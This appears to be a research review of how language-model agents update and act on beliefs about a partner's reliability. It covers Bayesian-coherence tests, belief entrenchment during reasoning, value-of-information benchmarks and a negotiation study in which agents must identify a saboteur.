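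A good test would use mirror-image records to give the agent equally surprising good and bad news. One partner gets four of its first five answers right and the sixth wrong. The other gets the opposite result on every answer, so four of its first five are wrong and the sixth is right. With a uniform prior, a counting learner's expectation falls from 0.714 to 0.625 for the first partner and rises from 0.286 to 0.375 for the second. Both changes are 0.089, with a learning rate of 1/8. A Bayesian learner's rate normally falls as answers accumulate, but this can't create a difference between the two cases because the surprising answer comes sixth in both records.

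The prompt should state that every level of reliability is equally common and that a partner's reliability does not change. Otherwise, an agent might believe that good partners often get worse but bad ones seldom improve, and it could then reasonably react more to a failure than to a success.

The experimenter should also ask the agent how likely the partner's next answer is to be right, both before and after the surprise. The experimenter can then calculate the learning rates from these estimates without fitting a choice model. For example, a fall from 0.71 to 0.53 for the first partner and a rise from 0.29 to 0.38 for the second would give learning rates of 0.25 for the failure and 0.13 for the success. The experimenter can ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation so that the agent doesn't read its own estimate later.

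The agent should then decide whether to rely on the partner or pay to check its answer. Either way, it should learn whether the answer was right, because otherwise an agent that distrusted a partner might stop receiving evidence about it. If the agent's stated probabilities respond equally to good and bad news but it keeps relying on a partner after failures, the asymmetry is in its choices rather than its beliefs. The experimenter could also vary whether the agent picked the partner, passed it over or only observed its work, while keeping the partner's record the same. This would show whether the effect of choice that Schubert and colleagues found with slot machines extends to partners.

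To estimate learning rates from the choices as well, the experimenter first needs to check that the method can recover known rates, a check called parameter recovery. The experimenter simulates learners on the planned task, some with equal rates for gains and losses, some with a higher rate for gains and some with a higher rate for losses, and fits the model to their choices. The fitted rates should match the simulated ones. Sohail and colleagues did this for a second game, rock-paper-scissors, and recovered the parameters of the best-fitting models well.

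The simulations should also include a counting learner and an agent that only repeats its last choice. If either one appears optimistic or pessimistic in the fit, the experimenter needs to add a falling learning rate or a habit term, or change the task. Varying the cost of checking would help, because an agent that relies on its partner at every cost reveals little about its beliefs. Using many different records would also help, rather than running the same one hundreds of times. Once the real agents have played, the experimenter should simulate new players from the fitted parameters and confirm that they rely on partners, and switch to checking, about as often as the agents did.

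## Are agents' updates consistent with Bayes' rule over many rounds?

An agent that reacts equally to good and bad news can still break Bayes' rule over a long game. It may respond less and less to equally strong evidence, or change its estimate when nothing new has happened. The prior matters less as rounds accumulate, so an unusual starting belief becomes a weaker explanation for such behavior. But in a long game, the prompt may no longer contain the whole record, so missing evidence could also explain it. The behavior shows incoherence only if neither a different prior nor missing evidence could account for it.

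### Why a model might learn like a Bayesian

Language models are first trained to predict text. Suppose some of that text records the successes and failures of partners who vary in reliability. The best prediction of what follows eight successes and a failure depends on how likely each kind of partner is to produce that record and how common each kind is in the training data. Bayes' rule combines these two quantities, with the second serving as the prior. Training for prediction could therefore produce a model that acts like a Bayesian learner without being programmed to.

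Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (not the team behind the trust-game study) made an argument of this kind in 2021. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, describes it as a result for stylized settings, in which a network trained on many tasks can implicitly perform a Bayesian update on the examples in its prompt. A real model only approximates the ideal predictor, and may do so badly for records unlike anything in its training data, such as 30 rounds of a game with invented payoffs. Companies also train models further to follow instructions, a different goal from predicting text.

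Kang extends the idea to repeated games. In this theory, each agent draws one hypothesis about its partner at random, with the probabilities given by its posterior, and plays the best response to that hypothesis instead of weighing them all. An agent that is 90% sure its partner plays tit-for-tat and 10% sure its partner always defects would treat it as a tit-for-tat player nine times out of ten. Kang proves that the expected loss from this method is no more than the chance that two independent draws would disagree, here 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The loss disappears as the agent becomes certain. Play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

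The proof needs several assumptions:

- Agents update by Bayes' rule, and their priors don't rule out anything that can actually happen.
- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes its partner's true one.
- The record eventually singles out the true strategy, or a group of strategies that all leave the agent facing the same decision.
- The payoffs don't belong to a class of adversarial games in which learning and best responding conflict.

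Kang therefore shows what follows if agents are Bayesian, and relies on earlier research for the claim that they are. But *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which Kang cites in support, concluded that they are not. Kang also tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B playing copies of itself in five games, and play developed as the theory predicted. However, in the version that implemented the theory, the model only had to pick its opponent's strategy from a short list. A program then simulated the possible responses and chose the best one. The theory also guarantees only eventual convergence, and many experiments with agents last just ten rounds.

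### Can a model change its own mind?

As we saw, a counting learner never expects its estimate to rise or fall on average. If it puts the chance that the tenth budget figure is right at 0.818, it must therefore give the same probability for the hundredth:

P(figure n + 1 is right | record) = P(figure n + k is right | record), for every k.

Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with no expected rise or fall a martingale.

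Falck and colleagues tested this by having models continue a record of outcomes. In one task, they gave a model 50 random outcomes, with the probability of success fixed at 30, 50 or 70%. The model then generated more outcomes one at a time, with each added to its prompt. Generated outcomes contain no new information, so the model's average prediction over many continuations should not change. If it rises from 70% to 75%, the model has formed a new belief from its own guesses, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

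Over 25 invented outcomes, most of the six models stayed within the range expected of a learner that counts outcomes, but GPT-4 fell outside it when the success rate was 30 or 50%. Over 100 outcomes, models left the range more often. They did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a short test with patient records written in words. An unusual prior does not explain these failures of coherence. In one comparison, replacing the uniform prior with one with an expected success rate of only 8% changed the acceptable range by about 0.0001. All six models are now old.

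A model also has more chances to depart from Bayesian prediction in a longer continuation. If it had a 1% chance of doing so at each step, it would depart at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 outcomes and 63% of continuations of 100. A failure over 100 steps could therefore come from either a rare lapse or steady drift.

The test is less suited to partners who can change. One learner described earlier allows a 2% chance of the partner switching between a good and a bad state. After failures in games 1 and 2, it gives the partner a 33% chance of success in game 3, but about 63% in a distant game, when the two states are almost equally likely. Under the learner's own model, its predictions will rise on average, yet it follows Bayes' rule exactly. Falck and colleagues therefore limit the test to data whose order carries no information. Conversely, a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a single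 fixed rate would pass, because its errors average zero under its own predictions, even though its estimates depend on the order of events.

A model is also incoherent if reordering the same outcomes changes its predictions even though its information implies that order is irrelevant. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that the useful question is how much this reduces predictive accuracy. They found that models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian learner's than to those of a learner that repeats the observed success rate. After eight successes in eight attempts, repeating the observed rate would mean predicting another success with certainty, while a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would give it a 90% probability. They traced the order effects to positional encoding, which represents each word's position in the prompt.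 A model could therefore violate Bayes' rule and still make predictions close to a Bayesian learner's.

### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes of belief while models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at the start and at the end, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

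change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

M is zero if the starting belief does not predict which way the model's belief will move. A positive M means beliefs tend to move further toward the side they started on. With M = 0.1, for example, questions that start at 0.8 shift upward by 0.06 more, on average, than questions that start at 0.2. He et al. found this pattern, which they call belief entrenchment, in several model families, including GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama.

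Unlike the test with invented outcomes, this one can flag a Bayesian learner whose only fault is a poor prior. Suppose every partner either always succeeds or always fails, but a counting learner starts with a uniform prior. After one outcome, its estimate is 0.67 or 0.33, and the next outcome moves it to 0.75 or 0.25. That gives M = 0.5, a very high score for a learner that updated correctly but started with too cautious a prior.

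The models' first answers may also have been too cautious, but some of the entrenchment is probably real. If caution were the whole explanation, hardening should have made the forecasts more accurate, but He and colleagues found that higher scores went with lower accuracy. The study concerned open questions rather than partners, but an agent that reasons at length about a teammate could harden its opinion in the same way between answers.

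### Do updates match the strength of the evidence?

The most direct evidence comes from Sobotka and colleagues, who compared each change in an agent's belief with the change warranted by the latest observation. The agent repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent of one of two types. In one example, the first type chose action A 28% of the time and the second chose it 63% of the time. The prompt gave the agent these likelihoods and listed every previous move.

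If the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should be multiplied by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. An agent that started at 50% should move to 69%. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Write b_t(1) and b_t(2) for the agent's probabilities for the two types after round t, and π₁(a) and π₂(a) for the probability that each type plays action a. The agent's actual update is

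Δ_t = log[b_t(1)/b_t(2)] − log[b_{t−1}(1)/b_{t−1}(2)],

and the update required by Bayes' rule is

Λ_t = log[π₁(a_t)/π₂(a_t)].

The Bayesian coherence coefficient for round t is the correlation between Δ_t and Λ_t across many games. An odd starting belief can't lower the score, because each update is measured from the agent's own previous belief and the prior cancels out. The update required by a given outcome also stays the same throughout the game, because the success rates are known and only the partner's type is uncertain. An A should change the odds by a factor of 2.25 in round 20, just as in round 2. A learner that estimated the success rate by counting would react less to a failure after a long record, because it would have become sure of the rate.

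A correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the updates. An agent that halved every update in log odds, for example by multiplying the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.25, would still have a correlation of 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also fitted a line to the actual updates against the required ones. The slope would be 0.5 for that agent and 1 for a Bayesian.

In the early rounds, the beliefs that probes decoded from Llama 3.1 70B came close to this standard, with a high correlation and a slope near 1. Coherence then declined. The table shows how soon the coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value in this game and two others. The other two are a three-player poker game and The Chameleon, in which players try to work out which of them doesn't know a secret word.

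| Game | What the agent has to infer | Games in the sample | Coefficient below half its initial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action game | Opponent's type | 800 | By round 10 |
| Three-player poker | Opponent's card | 2,000 | By turn 3 |
| The Chameleon | Which player is the chameleon | 1,168 | By turn 3 |

The slope fell below 1 as well, so Llama's beliefs still mostly moved in the right direction in later rounds, but not far enough. Stated beliefs started out less coherent than decoded ones and also got worse. The decline persisted when the researchers presented the two-action game as a series of decisions by a company's chief executive.

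For the two-action game, neither a different prior nor limited memory can explain this decline, because the prior cancels out and ten rounds take up only ten short lines of the prompt. Part of the decline could still come from a limit on how finely the model expresses or represents high confidence. If one type plays A 90% of the time and the other 10%, three As in a row should make an agent 99.9% sure that its partner is the first type. An agent that never goes above 99% would appear to ignore further evidence, though this would make little practical difference. The standard is also less reliable in the other two games, where the researchers had to use a model's own probabilities to estimate how likely each player was to act as it did.

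Since outsiders can't decode beliefs from closed models, Sobotka and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their beliefs in 500 two-action games. Coherence and slope declined for all three, but more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered. Written reasoning seems to help a model keep using the record, but it did not prevent the decline.

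### What decoded beliefs reveal

In four of the five tasks that Sobotka and colleagues used, beliefs decoded with probes were more accurate than stated ones. Probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type correctly more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, which required the agent to keep two separate tallies and combine them.

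The probes had an advantage in this comparison, however, because they were trained on hundreds or thousands of games with the correct answers supplied, while the model answered without such training. A probe may have learned to correct a consistent bias in how the model represents its opponent. The gap shows that the model's activations contain useful information missing from its answers, but recalibrating the model's stated probabilities might close some of the gap.

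Sobotka and colleagues also tested how easily a probe could recover each of the opponent's earlier moves from Llama's activations in round 15. The first and latest moves were easiest to recover, and the middle ones were hardest. This suggests that first impressions and recent events carry extra weight, though a move can be easy to recover without much influence on the model's belief. If the moves do influence the belief in this way, expecting partners to change wouldn't justify the extra weight on the first move, because a learner with that expectation would give that move the least weight. A learner that expects no change would weight all moves equally.

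Choosing the best response to its decoded beliefs would have raised Llama's expected payoff in about 95% of games. That figure counts gains of any size, including those in games where Llama already gave the better action a high probability. Still, Llama's choices were clearly flawed in at least one way, since it favored the action labeled A even when its decoded belief implied that B was better. By a similar measure, GPT-5.4 mini did much better. Best responses to its stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, though in 28.1% of three-action games.

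### Finding the right answer and losing it

Researchers can use a model's written reasoning to track how its beliefs change within a single round. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model, play 50 games of 30-round prisoner's dilemma against each of five scripted partners. They cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence, asked which of the five strategies the partner was using, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The table shows how often the model identified the partner correctly before it began reasoning and after it finished.

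| Partner | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 90.6% | 96.0% |
| Always cooperates | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3% | 51.4% |
| Random | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Grim | 9.7% | 20.7% |

In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had made the right one earlier in its reasoning. These rounds were about 46% of all tit-for-tat rounds. Those figures make reasoning look more harmful than it was, because overall accuracy was slightly higher after reasoning than before, and a model that wavers between five answers over dozens of sentences is likely to reach the right one at some point. Reasoning had a clearer effect on the model's choices. It lowered the average probability of cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner from 71% to 35%, although cooperating was the better policy.

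Some of the wrong identifications may be reasonable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. If the agent defects from the start, a tit-for-tat partner cooperates in round 1 and defects from then on, so only its first move distinguishes it from a partner that always defects. By round 12, the prompt shows rounds 2 to 11 and no longer includes that move. Ten rounds of mutual defection fit tit-for-tat, always defect and a grim partner that the agent has provoked. A Bayesian learner that saw only these rounds, and considered the five strategies equally likely beforehand, would give each of those three a probability of about one third.

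Limited memory could therefore explain why the model's average probability for tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.48 in the next ten and 0.43 in the last. But it does not explain the model's confidence well. A model with an ambiguous record should stay uncertain, but this one expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not it was right. Its beliefs also split into two groups, with a high probability for the true strategy in one and a low probability in the other.

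In round 10 of one game against tit-for-tat, before the window had removed anything, the model was almost certain that its partner was tit-for-tat from about the 50th sentence of its reasoning to the 67th. It then reconsidered one of its own earlier defections, and by the 75th sentence the probability of tit-for-tat was close to zero. By the martingale property, a coherent reasoner that is 95% sure of something should later fall to 5% or below in at most one case in 19. A single reversal proves little, but the researchers could count how often such reversals occurred across all their games.

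The clearest failure involved the random partner. Fewer than 1% of ten-round windows from such a partner are consistent with any of the other four strategies, so a model that initially gave random play some chance should almost always have identified it by round 11. Yet in the last ten rounds, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of only 0.39. Allowing for slips would explain this only if the model assumed that a tit-for-tat partner slipped about half the time. The low score for the grim partner is easier to justify. Until the model defects, grim play is identical to unconditional cooperation, so a Bayesian agent whose prior favors the simpler strategy would settle on unconditional cooperation.

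### Updates of the wrong size

Llama 3.1 70B also did badly in ordinary two-player poker. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of its stated beliefs about an opponent's hidden cards with two calculated answers, one based only on which cards remained and another that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the answer that ignored those actions. It also gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the calculation gave 66%.

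The model changed its beliefs as the opponent acted, but the changes were almost unrelated to the evidence. Their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06, and they were three to six times too large. A model can make updates this large and still respond too weakly to the evidence, so this result is compatible with the finding that the same model's decoded beliefs move too little in later rounds. The slope of the model's updates against the correct ones equals their correlation multiplied by the ratio of the model's spread to the correct spread. If the model's updates were three to six times as spread out as the correct ones, a correlation of 0.06 would give a slope of only about 0.2 to 0.4.

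Ilanyan and Jain describe the agents' updates as nearly fixed in size, regardless of how strong the evidence was. This looks like a failure of updating rather than an unusual prior, because no sensible view of poker makes every action equally informative. A different view of how opponents play could still explain some of the difference from the researchers' calculation. An agent that expects players to fold weak hands should consider those hands less likely and update differently after each bet.

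### A rival description for groups

Strict Bayesian updating becomes very demanding when many agents share their opinions. Suppose two neighbors each tell an agent that they are 80% sure of something, and the agent has no evidence of its own and starts at 50%. The agent should be 94% sure if the neighbors have independent evidence, but only 80% sure if they are both repeating the same report. To tell which is the case, it has to reconstruct where each opinion came from, and in a network an opinion may have passed through many other agents.

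Non-Bayesian social learning is a family of simpler models. As *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) explains, a fully Bayesian agent keeps track of everything it has observed and heard, while agents in these models combine only their neighbors' most recent beliefs. In the common version, an agent first applies Bayes' rule to its own new evidence. It then takes a weighted average of the logarithms of everyone's probabilities, its own included:

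new belief in θ ∝ ψ₁(θ)^w₁ × ψ₂(θ)^w₂ × …

Here θ is a possible answer, each ψ is one agent's belief after seeing its own evidence, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, the agent in the example ends up 72% sure, whether or not its neighbors' evidence is independent.

*Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues) tested this rule on networks of 12 and 23 gpt-oss-120b agents that had to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, the agents received private clues, such as "crime", and then read their neighbors' current probabilities. With equal weights, the rule predicted the agents' beliefs closely, and its error did not build up over the rounds. Both networks settled on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*.

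The experiment had much of the rule built into it. The researchers used one prompt for the private clue and another for the neighbors' beliefs, and neither included earlier rounds. An agent with no record of how its neighbors reached their opinions can't do the full Bayesian calculation, so any departure from Bayes' rule here reflects limited memory rather than incoherence. According to *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026), averaging logarithms in this way departs from Bayesian rationality only through imperfect recall, because agents treat a neighbor's current belief as a full summary of everything that neighbor has seen.

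Equal weights may also fit only orderly experiments like this one. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents take in only some of the information they receive from their network, and that a few sources end up with most of the influence. It cites earlier work in which agents followed their most confident peer even when a minority had better evidence. The weights in Firsova and colleagues' model represent how much each agent trusts its neighbors, but they stay fixed throughout, so an agent following this rule would give a neighbor as much weight after ten wrong answers as after ten right ones.

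## Do agents act on what they have learned about a partner?

An agent can estimate a partner's reliability correctly and still make a bad decision, because the right choice also depends on how much harm a failure would do, what drawbacks the alternatives have and whether the agent will need the partner again.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (October 2026), Chu and Huang describe an agent with three jobs. It can delegate each job to a partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds. A failure costs 4 on the first job, 8 on the second and 12 on the third, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. With a partner that is 70% reliable, delegating costs 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 on average. The agent should therefore delegate the first two jobs and buy the backup for the third, even though its belief about the partner is the same each time.

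### What evidence is worth

In the full version of this example, the agent can learn about the partner along the way. The first and third jobs need the same skill. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at this skill, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. A software update after the first job may change whether the partner is good at the skill.

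With no evidence from the first job, the agent should buy the backup for the third, at a cost of 3.50. But suppose it delegates the first job and sees the result. If the partner succeeds, which has a probability of 0.72, the agent should delegate the third job as well, at an expected cost of 3.18. If the partner fails, it should buy the backup. The expected cost of the third job becomes

0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.50 = 3.27,

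so the first result is worth 0.23 to the agent. This is the value of information: how much lower the agent's expected cost is if it can see the evidence before choosing. The first result has value because a success would change the agent's decision. The second job needs a different skill, so its result has no value for the third decision. The third result comes too late to be useful at all.

In another of Chu and Huang's scenarios, six of the seven models tested bought information that cost more than it was worth. An archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before starting work. Without the test, the expected cost of the whole task is 10.009. The test lowers the expected cost of the later decisions by only 0.046, so buying it raises the total to 10.262. One of the six, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made the best choice at every later stage after the source passed, so anyone who looked only at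 how it used the evidence would miss that buying the test was a mistake.

High stakes don't always justify a check either. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that can act on a claim, abstain, or verify it first for a penalty. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of a partner's answer and can run one check, which is right 90% of the time. The chance of an error falls from 20% to 2.7% if the check supports the answer, and rises to 69% if the check contradicts it. If the penalty is 1 for not using the answer and less than about 1.4 for an error, the agent should use the answer even when the check contradicts it. If the penalty for an error is more than 37, the agent should refuse the answer even when the check supports it. The check can be worthwhile only when the penalty for an error is between those two figures.

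A free check can't hurt an agent acting alone, because the agent can ignore the result. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that this no longer holds when several parties interact. For example, a partner might work less hard if it knows the agent is checking.

### Seven models and the best policy

Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios of this kind across 23 types of collaboration. In each one, the agent makes three decisions, such as whether to delegate, check, help the partner or take over. Because the prompt specifies the partner's behavior and all the costs, the researchers could compute the best policy by working backward from the last decision. The expected cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of the best choices that can follow it.

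This policy uses only what the agent has been able to observe. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) explains that comparing an agent with an all-knowing reference would mix up losses from not knowing something with losses from knowing it and failing to act.

GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. The table also covers two smaller sets of scenarios. In one set of 74, the agent could test either of two contributors before it learned whether one of them would be replaced. A test was worth its price in 42 of these and not in the other 32. In the other set, which had 15 scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more up front but revealed more about the partner.

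| Model | Optimal at all three stages | Bought an unneeded test (of 32) | Bought the right test when worthwhile (of 42) | Chose the more informative first action (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 42 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 38 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 36 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 36 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 38 | 1 |
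| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 33 | 3 |

The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect formatting. When the program couldn't read a reply, it counted an error and ended the scenario, so each model had more than 80 decisions it never reached.

Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in all but 5 of the 74 scenarios, so its 38 correct purchases are little evidence that it can tell when a test is worthwhile. The models did show some sense of which contributor to test. Of the 108 unneeded tests, 107 were on the contributor that was certain to stay, so the result would at least remain relevant. But 61 of the 108 would have been worthless even if they were free, because neither result would have changed the best later decision. Excessive checking can also do harm beyond the fees, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash's indecision got its players killed in Chen's escape game.

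In the 15 scenarios where learning justified its immediate cost, Sonnet made the opposite mistake. In one, an agent needs a shipping route and has two advisers. The expected immediate cost is 1.837 if the agent reserves both advisers' routes and 1.860 if it relies on one adviser. Reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked, while relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which helps with the next two shipments. Relying on one adviser therefore lowers the expected cost of the whole task from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet and Haiku each reserved both routes.

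Seven of these 15 scenarios had a counterpart in which the agent could learn about the partner by buying an audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven but never chose the more informative action in the original versions. Chu and Huang conclude that learning from ordinary work and being willing to verify are different skills. They may be right, but a model that buys nearly every available test would produce the same contrast without assessing what either option was worth.

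Knowing which partner is weaker is also not enough to decide whom to help. In an assembly task, the agent can pay to improve one of two contributors. Help would raise the weaker one's success rate from 55% to 77.5% and the stronger one's from 69% to 84.75%. Sonnet helped the weaker one, whose success rate would rise more, but the later jobs depend more heavily on the stronger one. Helping the stronger one would have given a total expected cost of 12.4 instead of 14.3.

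### Reacting and reacting correctly

An agent that becomes more cautious after a failure seems to be using the evidence, but it may have been too cautious to begin with. To distinguish these possibilities, Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories. The two histories in a pair usually differed in what the agent had observed about its partner. The model made one decision per history, each in a separate conversation. The best action differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in the other five.

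In one pair, a partner has done a job under a basic contract, and the agent chooses a contract for the next two jobs. If the first job passed inspection, the agent should keep the basic contract. If it failed, the agent should switch to a more expensive one that rewards good performance. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a pass, but in both cases they paid for more than they needed.

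The three-job example provides a pair of histories with the same best action. The partner succeeds at the first job in both histories, then succeeds at the second in one and fails in the other. Since the second job needs a different skill, the agent should delegate the third job either way. An agent that lost confidence in the partner across all skills would buy the backup after the failure.

Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek each changed or kept their choice correctly in all 36 pairs, but made the optimal choice both times in 35, 31 and 34 of them, respectively. The seven models together got at least one choice in a pair wrong in 28 cases, and in 20 of those the model still changed or kept its choice correctly. A study that measured only whether agents respond to evidence would have counted those 20 cases as successes.

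### Giving agents the right probabilities

The extra protection might come from underestimating the partner, or from planning badly with a correct belief. To distinguish these, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios with the exact probabilities added to the prompt. After a successful first job in the three-job example, they would tell the agent that the partner now has a 72.5% chance of being good at the skill the third job needs, but not which action to take.

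When the prompt contained the right probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, over 59 comparable decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight and made five new ones, over 46. The corrections suggest that wrong probabilities caused some of the original errors, but the eight new errors must have had another cause.

However, Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once. Haiku's six corrections and five new errors look much like the changes a model could make by chance when answering the same prompt twice. Rerunning the original prompts, without the probabilities, would show how many such changes to expect.

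The benchmark can also show only a limited amount about trust because, even in the original version, the prompt tells the agent what kinds of partner exist, how common they are and how often each succeeds. The agent only has to update a few probabilities and then plan up to three decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a current model can do this almost perfectly, but not that it would learn as well about a partner whose possible behavior the prompt didn't describe.

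### Finding the saboteur and losing the deal

In Sarker and colleagues' October 2026 negotiation study, one of the five parties secretly sabotaged the talks, and the agents had to work out for themselves whom to trust. Each of the 20 projects had five issues with four options apiece, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Each honest party had private scores for the options and a no-deal payoff it would receive if the talks failed. In every project, at least seven deals gave all four honest parties more than their no-deal payoffs.

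The parties took turns proposing a deal, for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passed if at least three of the other four accepted it. The saboteur could therefore never block a deal alone. Agents kept no transcripts from earlier projects, only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other parties. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating these scores:

- In the beta reputation system, described earlier, a program computes the score from the model's counts.
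- In the rubric method, the model rates five specified behaviors, such as how often a party's vote helped to sink a deal that failed narrowly, and chooses how to weight them.
- In the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria.

The researchers counted a saboteur as detected when an honest agent gave it a lower score than everyone else, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. The best scoring method depended on the model. Free-form scoring detected the saboteur about 98% of the time with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 75 to 89% of the time with Grok-4.1-Fast. The rubric detected it 74 to 77% of the time with Gemini and 96 to 97% with Grok. The beta system was never the best, but it detected the saboteur about 90 to 95% of the time with both models.

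When agents saw their trust scores without advice on how to use them, no scoring method significantly raised the share of projects that ended in a deal. The researchers then added instructions, such as that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available, and that a party whose votes never matched its words might be a lost vote. They also gave agents these instructions along with scores that other agents had formed without the instructions. The table shows the share of projects in which Grok agents reached a deal when one of the honest parties was a hard bargainer. Without any trust scores, that share was 45.5%.

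| Scoring method | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions | Scores formed and used with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

The middle column shows that the original scores contained useful information the agents weren't using. But the instructions are partly general advice about negotiating. When the researchers gave agents the instructions with random scores, 55.5% of projects ended in a deal. That isn't significantly more than 45.5%, but some of the improvement could still come from the advice alone.

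Any two rejections defeated a proposal, so if the saboteur voted no, one more rejection from an honest party was enough. In the version with two hard bargainers, about 90% of the failed Gemini negotiations with trust scores included a deal that every honest party should have preferred to no deal, but that one hard bargainer rejected along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely recognized in its private reasoning (0.8% of cases) that its own vote would be decisive. In one example, an agent expected two others to reject a deal and concluded that its own vote didn't matter. One of the two accepted, so the agent's rejection defeated the deal.

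The agents used trust when voting. Among proposals that beat their no-deal payoff, they accepted those from trusted parties 9 to 40 percentage points more often than those from distrusted ones. But a deal's terms are fixed once it passes, so it is worth the same whoever proposed it. Trust is more useful for predicting votes. Suppose an agent is offered a deal worth 75, would get 65 with no deal, and hopes for a later deal worth 90. Holding out makes sense only if the chance of getting the later deal is above 40%. If the agent knows that one party will never accept anything, the later deal needs the support of everyone else, which makes it less likely.

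The prompt told hard bargainers to reject barely acceptable deals by default, so not every rejection was a failure to use trust. Still, their stubbornness seems to have lowered payoffs. With one hard bargainer, Grok agents that used free-form scores and the instructions averaged 8.5 points above their no-deal payoff, compared with 5.9 for agents without trust scores.

Gemini formed the more accurate free-form scores but benefited less. The instructions changed its rate of agreement by at most 4 points in either direction. When a Gemini agent cast the deciding rejection, it ignored or dismissed its trust scores in its reasoning 74 to 94% of the time, compared with 10 to 16% for Grok. Some newer models had little need for trust in this task. With two hard bargainers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal about 95% of the time without any scores.

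### What agents say and what they do

The trust scores were the negotiators' own ratings of their partners, so the negotiators were failing to act on their own stated judgments. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, looked for this kind of inconsistency in the trust game. They had three older models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, play 50 invented characters. They asked each model how traits such as age or openness affect trust, then checked whether its characters, ranked by how much money they sent, followed the order its answer implied.

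The median correlation between the two rankings was between 0 and 0.83, depending on the model and the question. Explaining the trust game before asking lowered the correlation from 0.80 to 0.40 for two of the models and left the third at about 0.5. When the researchers put a model's stated rankings into its prompt for the game, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to nearly 0 for Gemma. The measure is crude because some traits had only two or three values, and with two values a correlation can only be 1 or −1.

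In a second experiment, which involved a particular partner rather than people in general, the models predicted how much their own character would send in each of six rounds, and then played. Each partner returned a fixed amount of $1, $3 or $5, or everything it had received if that was less. For most combinations of model and partner, predictions were less accurate for later rounds. The prompt for the predictions described the partner's rule, while the prompt for playing listed only the rounds so far, so the model had less information about the partner when it played. But this difference should matter less as the record of rounds gets longer, whereas the errors mostly grew.

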